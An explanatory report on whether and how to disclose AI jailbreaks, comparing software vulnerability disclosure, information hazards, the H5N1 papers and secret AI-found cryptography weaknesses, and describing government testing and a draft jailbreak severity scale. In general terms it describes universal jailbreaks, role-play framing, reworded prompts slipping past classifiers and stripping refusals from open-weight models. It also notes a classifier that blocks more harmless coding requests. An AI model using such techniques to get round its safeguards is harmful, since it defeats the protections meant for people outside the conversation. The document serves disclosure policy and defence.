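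Complaints from other researchers are better evidence that makers can damage coordinated disclosure. In 2024 the Zero Day Initiative criticised Microsoft for fixing a flaw without acknowledging that the Initiative had reported it, according to The Record. Haifei Li of the security company Check Point had a similar experience, and said that coordinated disclosure "can't be just one-sided". Katie Moussouris, who designed Microsoft's first bug bounty, thought that threats from companies drive finders to keep flaws to themselves, which she considered more harmful than publishing without warning. Naceri claimed that other researchers approached him after the dispute became public, and that some gave him flaws they had found.

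### Reporting a jailbreak

In *From bugs to bypasses* (2025), Britain's National Cyber Security Centre and AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, considered how to adapt this procedure to AI "safeguard bypasses", a term that covers jailbreaks. Professional Security reported that they suggested principles for programmes that pay for reports of bypasses and for programmes that give people a way to disclose them. They started from the cyber centre's toolkit for software flaws and drew on AISI's experience of judging a public competition to attack AI agents. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats*, they thought the bounty programmes at OpenAI and Anthropic could help in the way that vulnerability disclosure already helps ordinary software.

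There is some evidence that private reports lead to fixes. AISI found more than a dozen weaknesses in the safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent. According to the law firm Burges Salmon, OpenAI responded by changing the product, the enforcement of its rules and the training of its classifiers. CAISI, a US government team, reported two flaws in ChatGPT Agent that OpenAI fixed within one business day, although those involved conventional software flaws and the hijacking of an agent rather than a jailbreak. Both teams were government testers, and AISI had access to models and monitoring that outsiders don't see, so an independent video maker who emails the company is less likely to get the same response.

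A universal jailbreak may also work on several companies' models. *Policy Pulse* (2026), a newsletter on disclosure policy, calls such findings "coordination problems, not single-vendor bugs". Suppose a video maker finds a prompt that gets chatbots from three companies, A, B and C, to help with computer break-ins. She chooses a 30-day deadline, the same as Anthropic's new one for serious software flaws.

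- **4 January 2027.** She records how often the prompt works on each chatbot. Then she sends each company the prompt and her results, tells it that the other two have the same report, and says that she will publish on 3 February.
- **11 January.** She posts a short video that names the three products and gives both dates. It contains nothing about the technique.
- **13 January.** Company A has acknowledged the report and repeated the jailbreak. Company B has replied that it does not accept reports of jailbreaks. Company C has not answered.
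- **19 January.** After 15 days of silence from company C, she asks CERT/CC to contact it.
- **25 January.** Company A updates its classifier. She tests the change and finds that a slightly reworded prompt still works, so the company updates it again four days later, and this time both versions fail.
- **3 February.** The deadline arrives. Company A has a fix, B has refused to make one, and C is still silent.

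Under Project Zero's rules she would now publish the details. She has told the companies and given them time, and waiting longer would reward the two that did nothing. But if she reads the prompt aloud on YouTube, her viewers will have a working attack on B's and C's chatbots. Company A's customers may not be entirely safe either, since someone could look for another rewording of the published prompt.

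Project Zero's usual defence of publishing unfixed flaws does not help her much, because a jailbreak prompt is often the whole attack. Project Zero argued that its reports normally describe one part of an attack, and that anyone skilled enough to build the rest could probably have found another way in. This was reasonable for software in 2019, though AI has since made the remaining work easier.

Once the deadline passes on 3 February, she is free to publish, but she doesn't have to do so immediately or in full. If company C promises a fix by a definite date, she could give it 14 more days, until 17 February, as Project Zero used to do. She could also publish the names of the companies, their replies and her success rates, credit company A for its fix, and withhold the prompt. If the prompt produced only mild insults, she could reasonably publish it too.

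### Silence, deadlines and partial fixes

Company C is a realistic case. In October 2025 Rich Barton-Cooper reported a universal jailbreak to xAI, now SpaceXAI, with redacted evidence that its model had given clear instructions for a chemical weapon. He received only an automated reply. Two other researchers, Fire and Rokach, warned several makers about a universal jailbreak. Futurism reported that some did not respond and others said it was outside the scope of their bounty programmes. In *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors*, Piao, Li and Woods (2025) found that 36 percent of the 264 AI companies they examined had no channel for receiving reports.

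Defenders of coordinated disclosure can reply that deadlines exist for companies that don't respond. A finder who writes to one publishes a month later, with a record of having tried. The larger danger is signing away the right to publish, since Barton-Cooper and Gleave found that the NDAs in OpenAI's and Anthropic's bounty programmes have no end date. They would rather send reports through an independent clearinghouse, modelled on CERT/CC, that sets a limited embargo.

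This reply works well for mild jailbreaks and less well for dangerous ones. A deadline puts pressure on a company only if the finder might publish when it expires. Barton-Cooper could not responsibly have posted a way to get chemical-weapon instructions just because xAI ignored him, and a company in xAI's position can guess that. Such a finder can still credibly threaten to publish the fact that the jailbreak exists and that the company did not answer.

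There is also no common deadline for jailbreaks, since Project Zero's and Anthropic's new timetables were written for software. The right period could be shorter than for software, because chatbots are quick to update, or longer, because jailbreaks are hard to fix. Software researchers managed for years with different deadlines, so the exact length probably matters less than whether the finder sets a date at the start and gives every affected company the same one.

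The most serious objection is that a jailbreak may never be completely fixed, so there is nothing definite to wait for. Davies (2025) reported in *State of Jailbreaks* that AISI had jailbroken every leading model it tested. Google has declined to run a disclosure programme for jailbreaks, partly because it says fixing them takes long-term work across several disciplines. Barton-Cooper and Gleave dispute this and say some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks after being given a few examples.

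Fixes for other software can be incomplete too. One of Naceri's later exploits got around Microsoft's fix for an earlier one, and Project Zero has several times found that a maker's first fix was incomplete or introduced a new flaw. A partial fix can still be worth waiting for. Davies found that the time needed to jailbreak some models rose from 10 minutes to 7 hours within six months, which would put off many casual attackers. But he credited engineering investment in general for such gains, so they do not show how much any one private report achieves.

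An embargo also protects less when attackers have many other jailbreaks to use. Gleave and his colleagues found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of the four leading models they studied by combining simple techniques that were already public. Keeping one more jailbreak secret for a month would do little to protect those two models, but it would do more for a model that takes specialists days to break.

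With an open-weight model, an embargo cannot protect the copies people have already downloaded. A private report can still help the maker train its next version, and companies that offer the model to customers can add their own classifiers if someone warns them. An embargo of a month or so gives those companies time to add them.

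## The case for showing the failure but not the method

Someone who finds a jailbreak, warns the makers and waits out the deadline still has to decide what to publish. Some people would tell the public which model failed, what it agreed to do and how often, but share the prompt only with those who can fix the problem. Unlike an embargo, this restriction need not have an end date.

### Attack code and information hazards

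In October 2001 Scott Culp, who managed Microsoft's Security Response Center, posted an essay titled "It's Time to End Information Anarchy". Worms such as Code Red and Nimda had spread through Microsoft software that year, and Culp thought that researchers who published working attack code had made the worms easier to write. He wanted researchers to stop publishing instructions for exploiting flaws, because an administrator can install a fix without knowing how the attack works. He did not ask them to stop discussing the flaws themselves.

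eWeek, in *Killing the Messenger*, accused Microsoft's security team of refusing to own up to its mistakes. The magazine took Culp to mean that security firms should whisper problems to Microsoft and trust it to patch them. Microsoft did stand to gain from silence, but that does not make Culp wrong. His argument was weaker on the administrators. Microsoft had released fixes for the flaws behind Code Red and Nimda before the worms appeared, and many administrators had not installed them. A warning without a demonstration is easy to put off. But all those unpatched machines also made published attack code more useful to attackers.

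A decade later, in *Information Hazards* (2011), the philosopher Nick Bostrom called this kind of danger an information hazard, which he defined as a risk that comes from spreading true information that may cause harm or help someone cause it. One type, the data hazard, is specific information, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen. An idea hazard is a general idea that creates a risk even without the details. An attention hazard arises when someone draws attention to a dangerous fact that is already public.

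A jailbreak video can involve all of these. The prompt is data, and the news that fictional framing gets past a robot's refusals is an idea. A popular video about an old trick that still works adds nothing new, but the attention may lead thousands of people to try it. Under Culp's rule, a video leaves out the data but still conveys the idea and draws attention. Whether that is enough depends on how hard it is to turn the idea into a working attack.

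### The bird flu papers

Biologists tested a similar rule in 2011 and 2012. Two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, had made versions of the H5N1 bird flu virus that spread through the air between ferrets, which flu scientists use as stand-ins for people. H5N1 rarely infects humans, but it has killed about half of those known to have caught it. In December 2011 the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which advises the US government, recommended that *Science* and *Nature* publish the teams' conclusions but not the details that would let someone repeat the work.

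The board wanted only scientists and health officials with a good reason to see the full papers, but nobody had a workable way to choose those people, who were spread over many countries, or to keep the details from spreading beyond them. Some flu researchers also said they needed to know the mutations so they could watch for them in wild viruses. Experts convened by the World Health Organization in February 2012 favoured full publication after a delay. In March the board reviewed revised versions and reversed its position, unanimously on Kawaoka's paper and by 12 votes to 6 on Fouchier's. Both papers had been published in full by the end of June.

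The revisions had made it clearer that ferrets infected through the air with Fouchier's virus did not die of it, which many people following the dispute had not realised. Secrecy had let the work seem deadlier than it was. It had also come too late to hide the main result, that H5N1 could become airborne in mammals, because Fouchier had described it at a conference in September 2011.

A jailbreak prompt is easier to withhold than a list of mutations, because fewer people have a legitimate use for it. Whoever finds one can email it in an afternoon to every company whose model it works on and to a few testers. The H5N1 case is still a reason to plan that sharing in advance. The board proposed the redaction before anyone had set up a way to share the removed details, and the proposal lasted about three months.

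### When a blurred answer is too much

Some people would not show even a redacted answer on the most dangerous subjects, above all biological weapons. Suppose a video maker gets a chatbot to answer a question about a pathogen and blurs the body of the answer. Viewers may still be able to read the question, the headings and the first few words of each step. They would then learn which model to use, which question it accepted and roughly how the answer divides up the problem. This might save a determined amateur some time, though a specialist might learn nothing from it.

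The usual reply is that the general danger is no secret, since AI companies themselves announce that they test whether their models help with biological weapons, and that the public cannot judge how well those tests work if it never hears of a failure. This is a good reason to tell people about the failure, but it doesn't justify putting the answer on screen. A plain sentence describing the failure would tell an honest viewer almost everything that blurred text does, without showing headings that may still be legible.

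A finder with a universal jailbreak can also demonstrate it on something mild. If the same prompt gets both an insult and instructions for a nerve agent, she can film the insult and send the rest privately to the company and a tester. Viewers then see that the prompt defeats the model's refusals without seeing a dangerous answer. But companies defend some subjects much better than others, so a filmed insult doesn't prove that the prompt works on biology. Viewers have to take that more important part of the claim on trust.

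### What journalists and jailbreakers leave out

News organisations already follow something like Culp's rule. In October 2025 NBC News reported that it had used a jailbreak to get several OpenAI models to answer questions about making weapons, but it didn't give readers a prompt to copy.

The BBC reported in June 2026 on a British AI security start-up that had tested ChatGPT's image generator. The start-up found that small, innocent-looking changes to prompts for humorous pictures could produce images of sexual violence and gruesome crime scenes, according to The News International's *ChatGPT safety concerns grow over sexual, violent images created with simple prompts* (2026). The researchers also warned that people could use the model to make sexual deepfakes of real people. OpenAI said it had investigated "this trend" and added safeguards against that type of prompt.

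OpenAI's reply is some evidence that a company will act on a report that does not teach the public how to repeat the attack. It is weaker evidence that withholding the prompt kept anyone safe, because OpenAI's word "trend" suggests that many users had already found the trick. Redacting images also serves a different purpose, since a picture of sexual violence can harm viewers, and the people it depicts if they are real, whether or not anyone learns how to make another. Jim Nightingale, a researcher at the start-up, said that what he saw was artificial but had "ties to real images".

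Pliny the Liberator, the best-known advocate of open jailbreaking, withheld a universal jailbreak in July 2026. This was a single decision, and Pliny has not stopped publishing, but it shows that Pliny treats some methods differently from others, as Hobbs and Dodd did in their book on locks.

### Two cryptography announcements

AI companies have faced the same choice about their own discoveries. In late 2026, Anthropic published one set of cryptography results in full. Five days later, it joined OpenAI in announcing other results while keeping almost everything about those results secret.

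The published results concerned lattice cryptography, which hides secrets in high-dimensional grids that are easy to navigate with a key and very hard without one. Two US standards, ML-KEM for creating encryption keys and ML-DSA for digital signatures, use it to protect data against future quantum computers. An unreleased Anthropic model had found a quantum algorithm that solves some of the underlying problems faster than any known method, though only for very large keys. Anthropic showed the work to outside cryptographers on 16 November and published it, including the method, on 30 November.

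The reviewers' report, *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (Cryptography Incident Review Group [CIRG], 2026), explains why an attacker could do nothing with the method. The attack needs a large quantum computer, which nobody has. Even with one, breaking the smallest versions of ML-KEM and ML-DSA would take far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ operations.

The attack's running time explains why the advance can be both important and useless. It depends on n, the size of each structured component in the system, and k, the number of components. If k stays fixed, the time grows roughly as n to the power of log n, much slower than the exponential growth cryptographers had hoped for. But the exponent also grows with k. The standards keep n at 256 and add security by increasing k, the parameter with which the attack scales worst.

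On 2 December the US National Security Agency (NSA) urged the operators of the most sensitive government networks to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography, citing discoveries that AI companies had disclosed to it privately. Three days later Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) confirmed that each had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had told the US government promptly and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. They named no algorithm and withheld their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries.

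The two cases differed mainly in who depended on the system under attack. Nobody can use the lattice attack, so publishing it gave attackers nothing, while researchers gained a result they could check and build on. The secret weaknesses affect algorithms now in use. The companies did not announce this distinction as a rule, but it also fits what Anthropic had done earlier, in July. Its *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described attacks on HAWK, a signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers, and on a reduced version of the AES cipher. Neither attack affected a system in production.

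The time needed for a fix also mattered. Nobody can patch a weakness in mathematics, so users have to move to a different algorithm. Anthropic and OpenAI expect to finish moving in the first half of 2027. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre gives the highest-priority systems until the end of 2030 (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*). Matt Blaze faced a similar delay with master-keyed locks and published anyway, but he had signs that criminals already knew the method. Ollie Whitehouse, the British centre's chief technology officer, told journalists that he did not expect criminals to be able to exploit the new discovery.

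The most likely reason to keep the method secret, even if there is no immediate threat, is that attacks improve. CIRG expects other researchers to improve the lattice attack soon, and a published method would give attackers the same head start on algorithms still in use. Whitehouse said the threat would remain "the domain of national security", which suggests that a government might be able to exploit the weakness even if a criminal could not.

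### The cost of saying too little

Many people could act on the secret findings without knowing how the attacks worked. Eight large technology companies endorsed the NSA's guidance on the day it came out. This supports Culp's point that defenders often need the fix but not the attack method.

But the secrecy covered more than the method. CyberScoop's *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no 'immediate threat to the public'* (2026) noted that neither the companies nor the government had explained whether the attacks broke the affected algorithms or merely weakened the assumptions behind them. Without that explanation, people online feared that banks and much of the internet were days or weeks from being exposed, and cryptocurrency prices plunged. In *The world is not ending*, Caputo, Pantazi and Kay (2026) quoted a US official telling people not to hoard food.

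The experts didn't agree either. Soghoian (2026) collected their public statements in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*. Matthew Prince, chief executive of the internet company Cloudflare, said the government's warning was serious and advised people to assume that RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography, the two main systems behind web encryption, were both affected. Rob Joyce, formerly of the NSA, thought people were reading too much into the advice. Soghoian worried that panic would push organisations into rushed upgrades that could take down important systems.

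Most of this confusion came from not knowing what was affected and how badly. Anthropic and OpenAI had a reason not to name the algorithms, since rivals with capable models would then have known where to search. Someone reporting a jailbreak has much less reason to be vague. There are only a few leading chatbots and attackers try them all, so naming the model, the version, the kind of harm and the success rate gives away very little.

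### How much a hint gives away

The secrecy was also less complete than it looked. On the day of the NSA's announcement, the cryptographer Filippo Valsorda compared its wording with the agency's standing recommendations. He concluded in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory* (2026) that 256-bit elliptic curves, which are very widely used, were probably broken or much weaker than people had thought, while RSA might do as a stopgap. Bruce Schneier later wrote that a reliable source had told him one of those curves was broken, in the cryptographer's sense of the word. The government had not said which algorithms the discoveries affected, but if Valsorda was right, skilled readers could get a good idea from its guidance within hours of which ones to examine.

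The lattice results leaked through a cryptographic hash of their paper's title. Charles Hoskinson, a cryptocurrency executive, posted the hash before Anthropic published the results. A hash is a short string computed from a text. Anyone who has the text can recompute the hash, but the only practical way to recover the text from the hash is to guess. Posting it would let Hoskinson prove later that he had known the title. But Michael DeBono used two AI models to guess plausible titles until one matched, according to *Now It Can Be Told* (Aaronson, 2026).

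Scott Aaronson, a specialist in quantum computing, could not tell from the title how the algorithm worked, and wrote that he would have to wait for the paper to find out. He also drew too strong a conclusion from the title, writing at first that some of the main forms of post-quantum cryptography were "not really 'post-quantum' at all". After reading the paper, he added that the effect on real systems might depend heavily on whether someone could reduce the resources needed to add components (later version of his post, quoted in Tsai (2026), *Quasi-Polynomial Quantum Algorithms*).

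A rough calculation shows how far a summary can mislead. Someone who knew only that the running time was about n to the power of log n, and used the standards' value of 256 for n, would get 2 to the power of 64 steps (using base-2 logarithms and ignoring constants). That number is large but not absurd. CIRG put the real number beyond 2 to the power of 1,000.

Getting from a hint to a working method is usually much easier for a jailbreak than for a mathematical attack. A mathematician who knows that an attack on elliptic curves exists may still spend years failing to find it, but someone who hears that role-play made a robot fire a BB gun can try a dozen role-plays in a morning and ask another chatbot to write a hundred more. Describing the kind of technique is therefore riskier for jailbreaks. This hardly matters for a mild trick. If the jailbreak gets dangerous answers, a careful finder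 would leave out the technique altogether and cut anything from the footage that reveals it, such as the opening words of the prompt or the model's comments on the scenario.

### What viewers have to take on trust

Viewers of a redacted demonstration cannot tell a real failure from a convincing fake. A blurred paragraph might contain correct instructions for a weapon, nonsense or something unrelated. The finder may not know either, because few jailbreakers can judge whether a chemical or biological procedure would work. Redaction can also make a weak result look stronger, since viewers assume the hidden text was worth hiding. This gives a channel that earns money from alarming videos a reason to blur more than it needs to.

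Doubt also makes true warnings easier to dismiss. Recht (2026) condemned "irresponsible rumor mongering" about AI companies cracking encryption in *Cryptopocalypse* on 1 December, and the NSA confirmed a discovery the next day. Recht fairly answered the lattice attack by pointing out that nobody has a useful quantum computer, but neither he nor his readers could tell whether this point applied to findings they had not seen.

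Companies can exploit this kind of doubt. If a finder publishes only a redacted answer, the company can say that the answer was wrong, that it contained nothing a library does not have, or that the problem is already gone. The finder cannot prove otherwise without releasing what she withheld. Sending the company everything in private may convince its engineers, but it does not stop its press office from denying the problem in public. Private disclosure may not work even with the engineers, as Rich Barton-Cooper found when he wrote to xAI.

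### Verifiers, vetted access and later release

An independent expert can check the full result and tell the public what it means. CIRG did this well for the lattice attack. Newsroom America's *Anthropic Reports Advance in Lattice Cryptography, Says Current Security Systems Unaffected* (2026) describes CIRG as a newly formed panel of 21 experts. Some of its members had the results two weeks before publication. The group estimated the cost of the attack and published its reasoning. It also asked AI companies to report which systems had resisted their models and how much effort they had spent on each, because the public can learn little about what is still safe from a list of successes alone.

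CIRG was easier to trust because Anthropic then published the papers, which let other cryptographers check the panel's work. The British confirmation of the secret findings is harder to assess. Whitehouse said the discovery was new and valid, which makes a bluff by the companies very unlikely. But his agency had learned of it through classified channels, he would not name the algorithms, and he referred questions about the secrecy to the NSA. The public learned that a second institution believed the claim, but not how serious the weakness was.

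A verifier for jailbreaks would be closer to CIRG if it published everything except the prompt and the dangerous answers. It could run the prompt many times on a named version of the model, count the successes, and ask a specialist whether the answers were correct and more useful than what is already in print. Britain's AI Security Institute and FAR.AI have the skills to do this, but a YouTuber may have trouble getting their attention. Viewers would also need to know who paid for the check and who chose the checker, given that Anthropic decided which cryptographers saw its results first.

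Verifiers who have promised silence are also less useful to the public. As Soghoian understood it, the people who knew the findings were sworn to secrecy and risked losing access if they spoke, so they could not correct the rumours. The NDAs in some AI bounty programmes could put jailbreak testers in the same position. A better agreement would cover only the prompt and the harmful output, leaving testers free to discuss how serious the failure is and whether the company has fixed it.

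Vetted access goes further by giving the method itself to people who can use it for defence. For a jailbreak, these would include rival model makers, businesses that build products on the affected model, and academics who study safeguards. The H5N1 board never found a way to run such a scheme. For jailbreaks, a system that checks institutional credentials would exclude many of the most skilled jailbreakers, because they use pseudonyms. Each additional recipient would also make a leak more likely, since a prompt takes seconds to copy.

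Publishing the method later is the fullest answer to the problem of trust, because everyone can eventually check the claim. A finder can strengthen it by posting a hash of her prompt and transcripts on the day she reports them, so that when she publishes the originals, anyone can confirm that she has not changed them. She should add a long random string to the text before hashing it, which would have stopped DeBono from guessing Hoskinson's title. The hash proves only that she had the text on that date. To confirm that the prompt worked, a tester still has to try it before the company changes the model.

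Some methods may never have a safe release date. Anthropic and OpenAI have not given one for their cryptographic attacks, and moving everyone to new algorithms would not fully solve the problem. The NSA warns that adversaries are already collecting encrypted data in the hope of reading it later, so a method published in 2035 could still expose messages sent in 2026. Similarly, a prompt that gets weapon instructions out of an open-weight model will keep working on old copies of the model, because they never change. In such cases the finder can leave the prompt with the testers indefinitely.

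## How a jailbreak differs from a weak lock or a software bug

People who favor publishing everything cite Hobbs's lock-picking and the early software mailing lists, while people who favor telling the maker first cite the deadlines that Google and others set for software companies. These precedents help only where a jailbreak resembles a weak lock or a software bug, and it differs from both in several important respects.

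### Swire's two questions

Peter Swire, an American law professor, noticed that experts in two fields gave opposite advice about secrecy. People in computer security often said that there is no security through obscurity, while military and intelligence experts still believed the wartime slogan that loose lips sink ships. In *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security*, Swire (2004) tried to work out when each side is likely to be right. He asked how much a disclosure helps attackers by telling them something they would not have found themselves, and how much it helps defenders by showing them a fix or alerting more of them to the problem. The answers to these two questions give four cases.

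| | Helps defenders a lot | Helps defenders little |
|---|---|---|
| Helps attackers little | Open source | Public domain |
| Helps attackers a lot | Information sharing | Military |

Swire thought computer flaws differ from military secrets largely because attackers can try again. A hidden minefield works best against the first soldiers to walk into it. Someone attacking mass-market software can fail a thousand times at home and learn from each failure, so hiding how the software works achieves little. Chatbots are just as easy to probe, although a company can close the accounts of people it catches. This favours openness, since a safeguard that depends on secrecy probably won't last.

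Swire's conclusion about defenders, however, counts against publishing jailbreaks. He found that disclosure helps defenders most when there are many separate users to protect, no way to warn only the friendly ones, and no central authority to put the defence in place. Owners of master-keyed buildings meet all three conditions, but users of a hosted chatbot, which runs on its maker's servers, do not. One company can change the model for everyone, and a finder can write to that company privately. Posting the prompt instead shows viewers how the attack works but gives them nothing to install. Publication may still put pressure on the company, but that is a different benefit from informing defenders.

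A familiar role-play trick therefore belongs in the public-domain case, where repeating it makes little difference. A new universal jailbreak that extracts dangerous answers is closer to the military case, as long as the companies respond to private reports. If they ignore those reports, it moves towards the information-sharing case, because publishing may be the only way to reach the businesses that build products on the model.

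When Swire posted his paper to the Full Disclosure mailing list, Aitel (2004), of the security company Immunity, replied that comparing physical and computer security was wrong. People notice when someone steals a chair, but they may not know when someone has broken into their computer. Jailbreaks differ in whether anyone besides the attacker can detect them. A company that keeps records of conversations could search them for a reported prompt and see whether anyone else has used it. With an open-weight model, only the attacker sees the conversation.

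### Four kinds of flaw

| | Master-keyed locks | Software bugs | Jailbreaks of hosted models | Jailbreaks of open-weight models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How fast a fix reaches users | Often years, because owners have to replace hardware | Days to months, depending on when users install the update | At once, when the company has one | Never, for copies people have already downloaded |
| Whether a fix closes the whole class | Yes, if the owner gives up master keys | It usually closes one flaw, and similar flaws remain | Rarely, since a reworded prompt may still work | No |
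| Whether the flaw carries over to rival products | Yes, across the five brands Blaze tested | Usually only if the products share code | Often | Often |
| How much skill it takes to copy | Little, with instructions | Little if the finder publishes attack code, otherwise a lot | Very little for a single prompt | Very little, and nobody can close the attacker's account |
| Who suffers | Owners and occupants | Mostly the software's users | Mostly people outside the conversation | Mostly people outside the conversation |

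The biggest advantage of a hosted model is that its developer can fix it quickly. The developer can also take the model offline while working on a fix, which a lock maker can't do with its locks. In June 2026 Amazon researchers reported a way to make Claude Fable 5, an Anthropic model, identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards. The US government acted on the report on 12 June, and Anthropic took the model offline. Eighteen days later, Anthropic announced in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99 percent of cases. Everyone who used the model from 1 July had the new protection without installing anything.

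The fix addressed only one technique, and the new classifier also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary coding. Anthropic acknowledged that making any model fully resistant to jailbreaks is probably impossible, and that software flaws are generally easier to find and patch.

In *Robust AI Security and Alignment*, Vassilev (2025), a scientist at the US standards agency NIST, proved that for any finite set of guardrails, at least one prompt will get past them all. The proof adapts a theorem that the logician Kurt Gödel published in 1931, which showed that a finite set of mathematical rules will always leave some true statements unproved. If a company adds a rule to block such a prompt, it has a new finite set of guardrails, and the same limit applies.

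An attacker can't learn from the proof what the prompt is or how long it would take to find. In Help Net Security's *Every set of AI guardrails can be broken by the right prompt* (2026), Vassilev describes his aim as reaching a point where "the cost of finding new exploits exceeds attackers' resources". No fix is perfect, but a finder still has reason to wait a while for one that increases the time needed for the next attack from minutes to days.

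Companies can also make jailbreaking harder across many techniques at once. Anthropic's *Next Generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes a system in which a probe that uses little compute monitors the model's internal activity and passes suspicious exchanges to a stronger classifier, which checks both sides of the conversation. When the company announced the system, nobody had yet found a universal jailbreak for it.

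Jailbreaks are also more likely than most software bugs to work across different products. A bug normally affects the product that contains the faulty code, but the same persuasive trick may work on chatbots from several companies and on their successors. 0DIN's *One jailbreak made headlines we already had 11* reports that 11 techniques the firm already knew about still worked on Fable 5. 0DIN pays for jailbreak reports and has an interest in showing that many exist, but the claim fits what FAR.AI found when it combined old public techniques.

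Who suffers from a flaw, the last row of the table, affects how hard companies try to fix it. A building owner who ignores a warning about master keys risks their own property, but if a jailbroken chatbot helps a fraudster, the victim loses the money, while the company may be embarrassed. Companies therefore have less reason to fix jailbreaks promptly, which strengthens the case for public pressure, even though the victims can do little with the method themselves. According to a London School of Economics blog post, disclosure may also harm poorer or less sophisticated people more than others.

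### How much harder safeguards have become to break

The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* explains how the Institute measured the increase from 10 minutes to 7 hours that Davies, one of its testers, reported. The Institute's experts posed as attackers and timed how long they took to find a universal jailbreak for requests about biological misuse in each of two leading models. The second model took about 40 times as much effort, though the two jailbreaks worked about equally well.

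The 40-fold difference is evidence of better safeguards, but it partly reflects whether an attack had already been published. The team broke the first model with a public attack and had to develop a new one for the second. If the Institute had put its seven-hour jailbreak on YouTube, an attacker could have copied it in minutes, and it would have worked until the company blocked it.

Progress has also been uneven. Davies described a model that took about 5 hours to jailbreak on biological misuse but about 10 minutes on other harmful requests. Across recent models from different companies, the time ranged from around 30 minutes to around 5 hours. He called time a rough measure. It is an even rougher guide to what the public can do, because the Institute expects novices to take far longer than its experts. He also said his team's attacks became more sophisticated whenever the defences improved.

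The Institute found almost no relationship between how capable a model is and how hard it is to jailbreak. In data from a public competition, differences in capability accounted for only about 10 percent of the variation in robustness. The effort companies put into safeguards mattered more. This supports the case for putting pressure on companies, because a company that tries harder can make its model more secure.

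The time someone spent finding a jailbreak is a clue to whether other people already have it. They probably do if it took ten minutes, but they may not if it took a specialist seven hours. Publishing the seven-hour jailbreak would save each attacker who copied it most of a working day.

A jailbreak prompt for an open-weight model keeps working on old copies, but publishing it may add less danger than this permanence suggests. The UK AI Security Institute says that basic techniques can cheaply remove such a model's trained refusals altogether, and that attackers can turn off the classifiers around it. Someone who can do this doesn't need a jailbreak, so the prompt mainly helps people who lack even these basic skills.

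### Why AI research may favour attackers

In 2019 OpenAI held back the full version of its text generator GPT-2 because it feared misuse. Critics replied with arguments from computer security, saying that malicious people would build their own version anyway and that openness would help defenders prepare. Two master's students at Brown University rebuilt the model and published it to show that holding it back was futile.

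Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, questioned whether those arguments apply outside computer security. They accepted that publishing software flaws often helps defenders, at least after the maker has had time to prepare. Patches are often easy to write, they usually remove the flaw completely, and computers can install them automatically. Someone else will probably find the flaw anyway. They gave master-keyed locks as one example where the case for publishing fails, because fixes are slow and expensive.

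Shevlane and Dafoe thought AI was often closer to locks than to software. For example, criminals had recently used synthetic speech to imitate a company's chief executive on the telephone. They exploited people's habit of recognising one another by voice, which is useful and very hard to change. If AI misuse typically exploits ordinary social habits, defenders gain less from learning about an attack than programmers gain from learning about a bug. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publication would worsen security in a significant fraction of AI cases, and more often than in computer security.

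They were writing about research and new models, so their conclusion does not transfer directly to jailbreaks. The company that hosts a chatbot can fix it centrally, which is a condition they said favours disclosure. But the fix does not protect people from a convincing scam that the chatbot has already helped someone write, and companies cannot update people as they update software. A few model makers can do most of the useful defensive work, and a private report is enough for them to do it.

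Shevlane and Dafoe's framework also helps to identify which attackers gain from a video. They described a "Goldilocks zone" of people who are skilled enough to use knowledge but not skilled enough to discover it. Copying a prompt takes almost no skill, so for a jailbreak the zone could include nearly anyone. Using the model's answer can take more skill. A beginner might be able to use working malware, but making a nerve agent from instructions still requires chemicals, equipment and some competence. Shevlane and Dafoe also noted that the channel matters, because attackers benefit only from what they read and understand. A video is easier to follow than a research paper.

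Shevlane and Dafoe argue that researchers should not justify publishing something by saying that someone else soon will, as jailbreakers often do. If everyone reasons that way, everyone publishes, so they suggested that each person ask which decision they would want the whole field to make. I think this reasoning is right for a norm for video makers, but it is weaker when the prompt is already on a public website, where one more copy adds little.

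Their analysis covers only security. They deliberately left out other benefits of openness, including holding laboratories to account, which was Schneier's political reason for publishing.

### A scale for jailbreak severity

Most of these arguments depend on how bad the jailbreak is, and companies have had no common way to say so. In July 2026 Anthropic published a draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, which it was developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It covers only jailbreaks that help with computer attacks. The five levels run from CJS-0 (informational) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. A jailbreak gets a score on four axes:

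- **Capability gain** is the uplift, or how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools already available.
- **Breadth** is the number of different targets or kinds of attack the same technique works on.
- **Ease of weaponization** is how little effort and skill with chatbots an attacker needs to turn the technique into a working attack.
- **Discoverability** is how easily an attacker can get hold of the technique.

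The scores add up to a provisional level. A jailbreak with no capability gain is CJS-0 whatever its other scores would have been. Assessors may raise the provisional level, for example when nobody expects a fix soon, but they may not lower it.

Anthropic used Log4Shell to explain capability gain. Log4Shell was a flaw in Log4j, a component that many programs use to record what they do, and Oracle listed it at 10.0, the maximum on the usual scale for software flaws. If a jailbroken model had found Log4Shell in December 2021, when no other tool could, the jailbreak would have been serious. Today every scanner detects Log4Shell, so the same behaviour would be CJS-0.

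The Amazon report is a real example of this reasoning. Anthropic checked the vulnerabilities Fable 5 had found and discovered that many less capable models could find them too. Fable 5 had also written code to exploit one of them, and every other model the company tested could do the same. By this measure, the jailbreak added very little to what attackers could already do, though Anthropic was judging its own product.

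Publishing a jailbreak raises its severity score, because a technique gets zero for discoverability while a trusted finder keeps it confidential and full marks once it is public. Techniques that a tester could find with ordinary effort score in between (Mitchell, 2026, *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*). One of Anthropic's examples of a CJS-4 jailbreak is a publicly shared prompt that turns off safety behaviour across many kinds of attack. A finder who posts such a prompt makes it more severe, so she can't use the higher score to argue that the public needed to see it.

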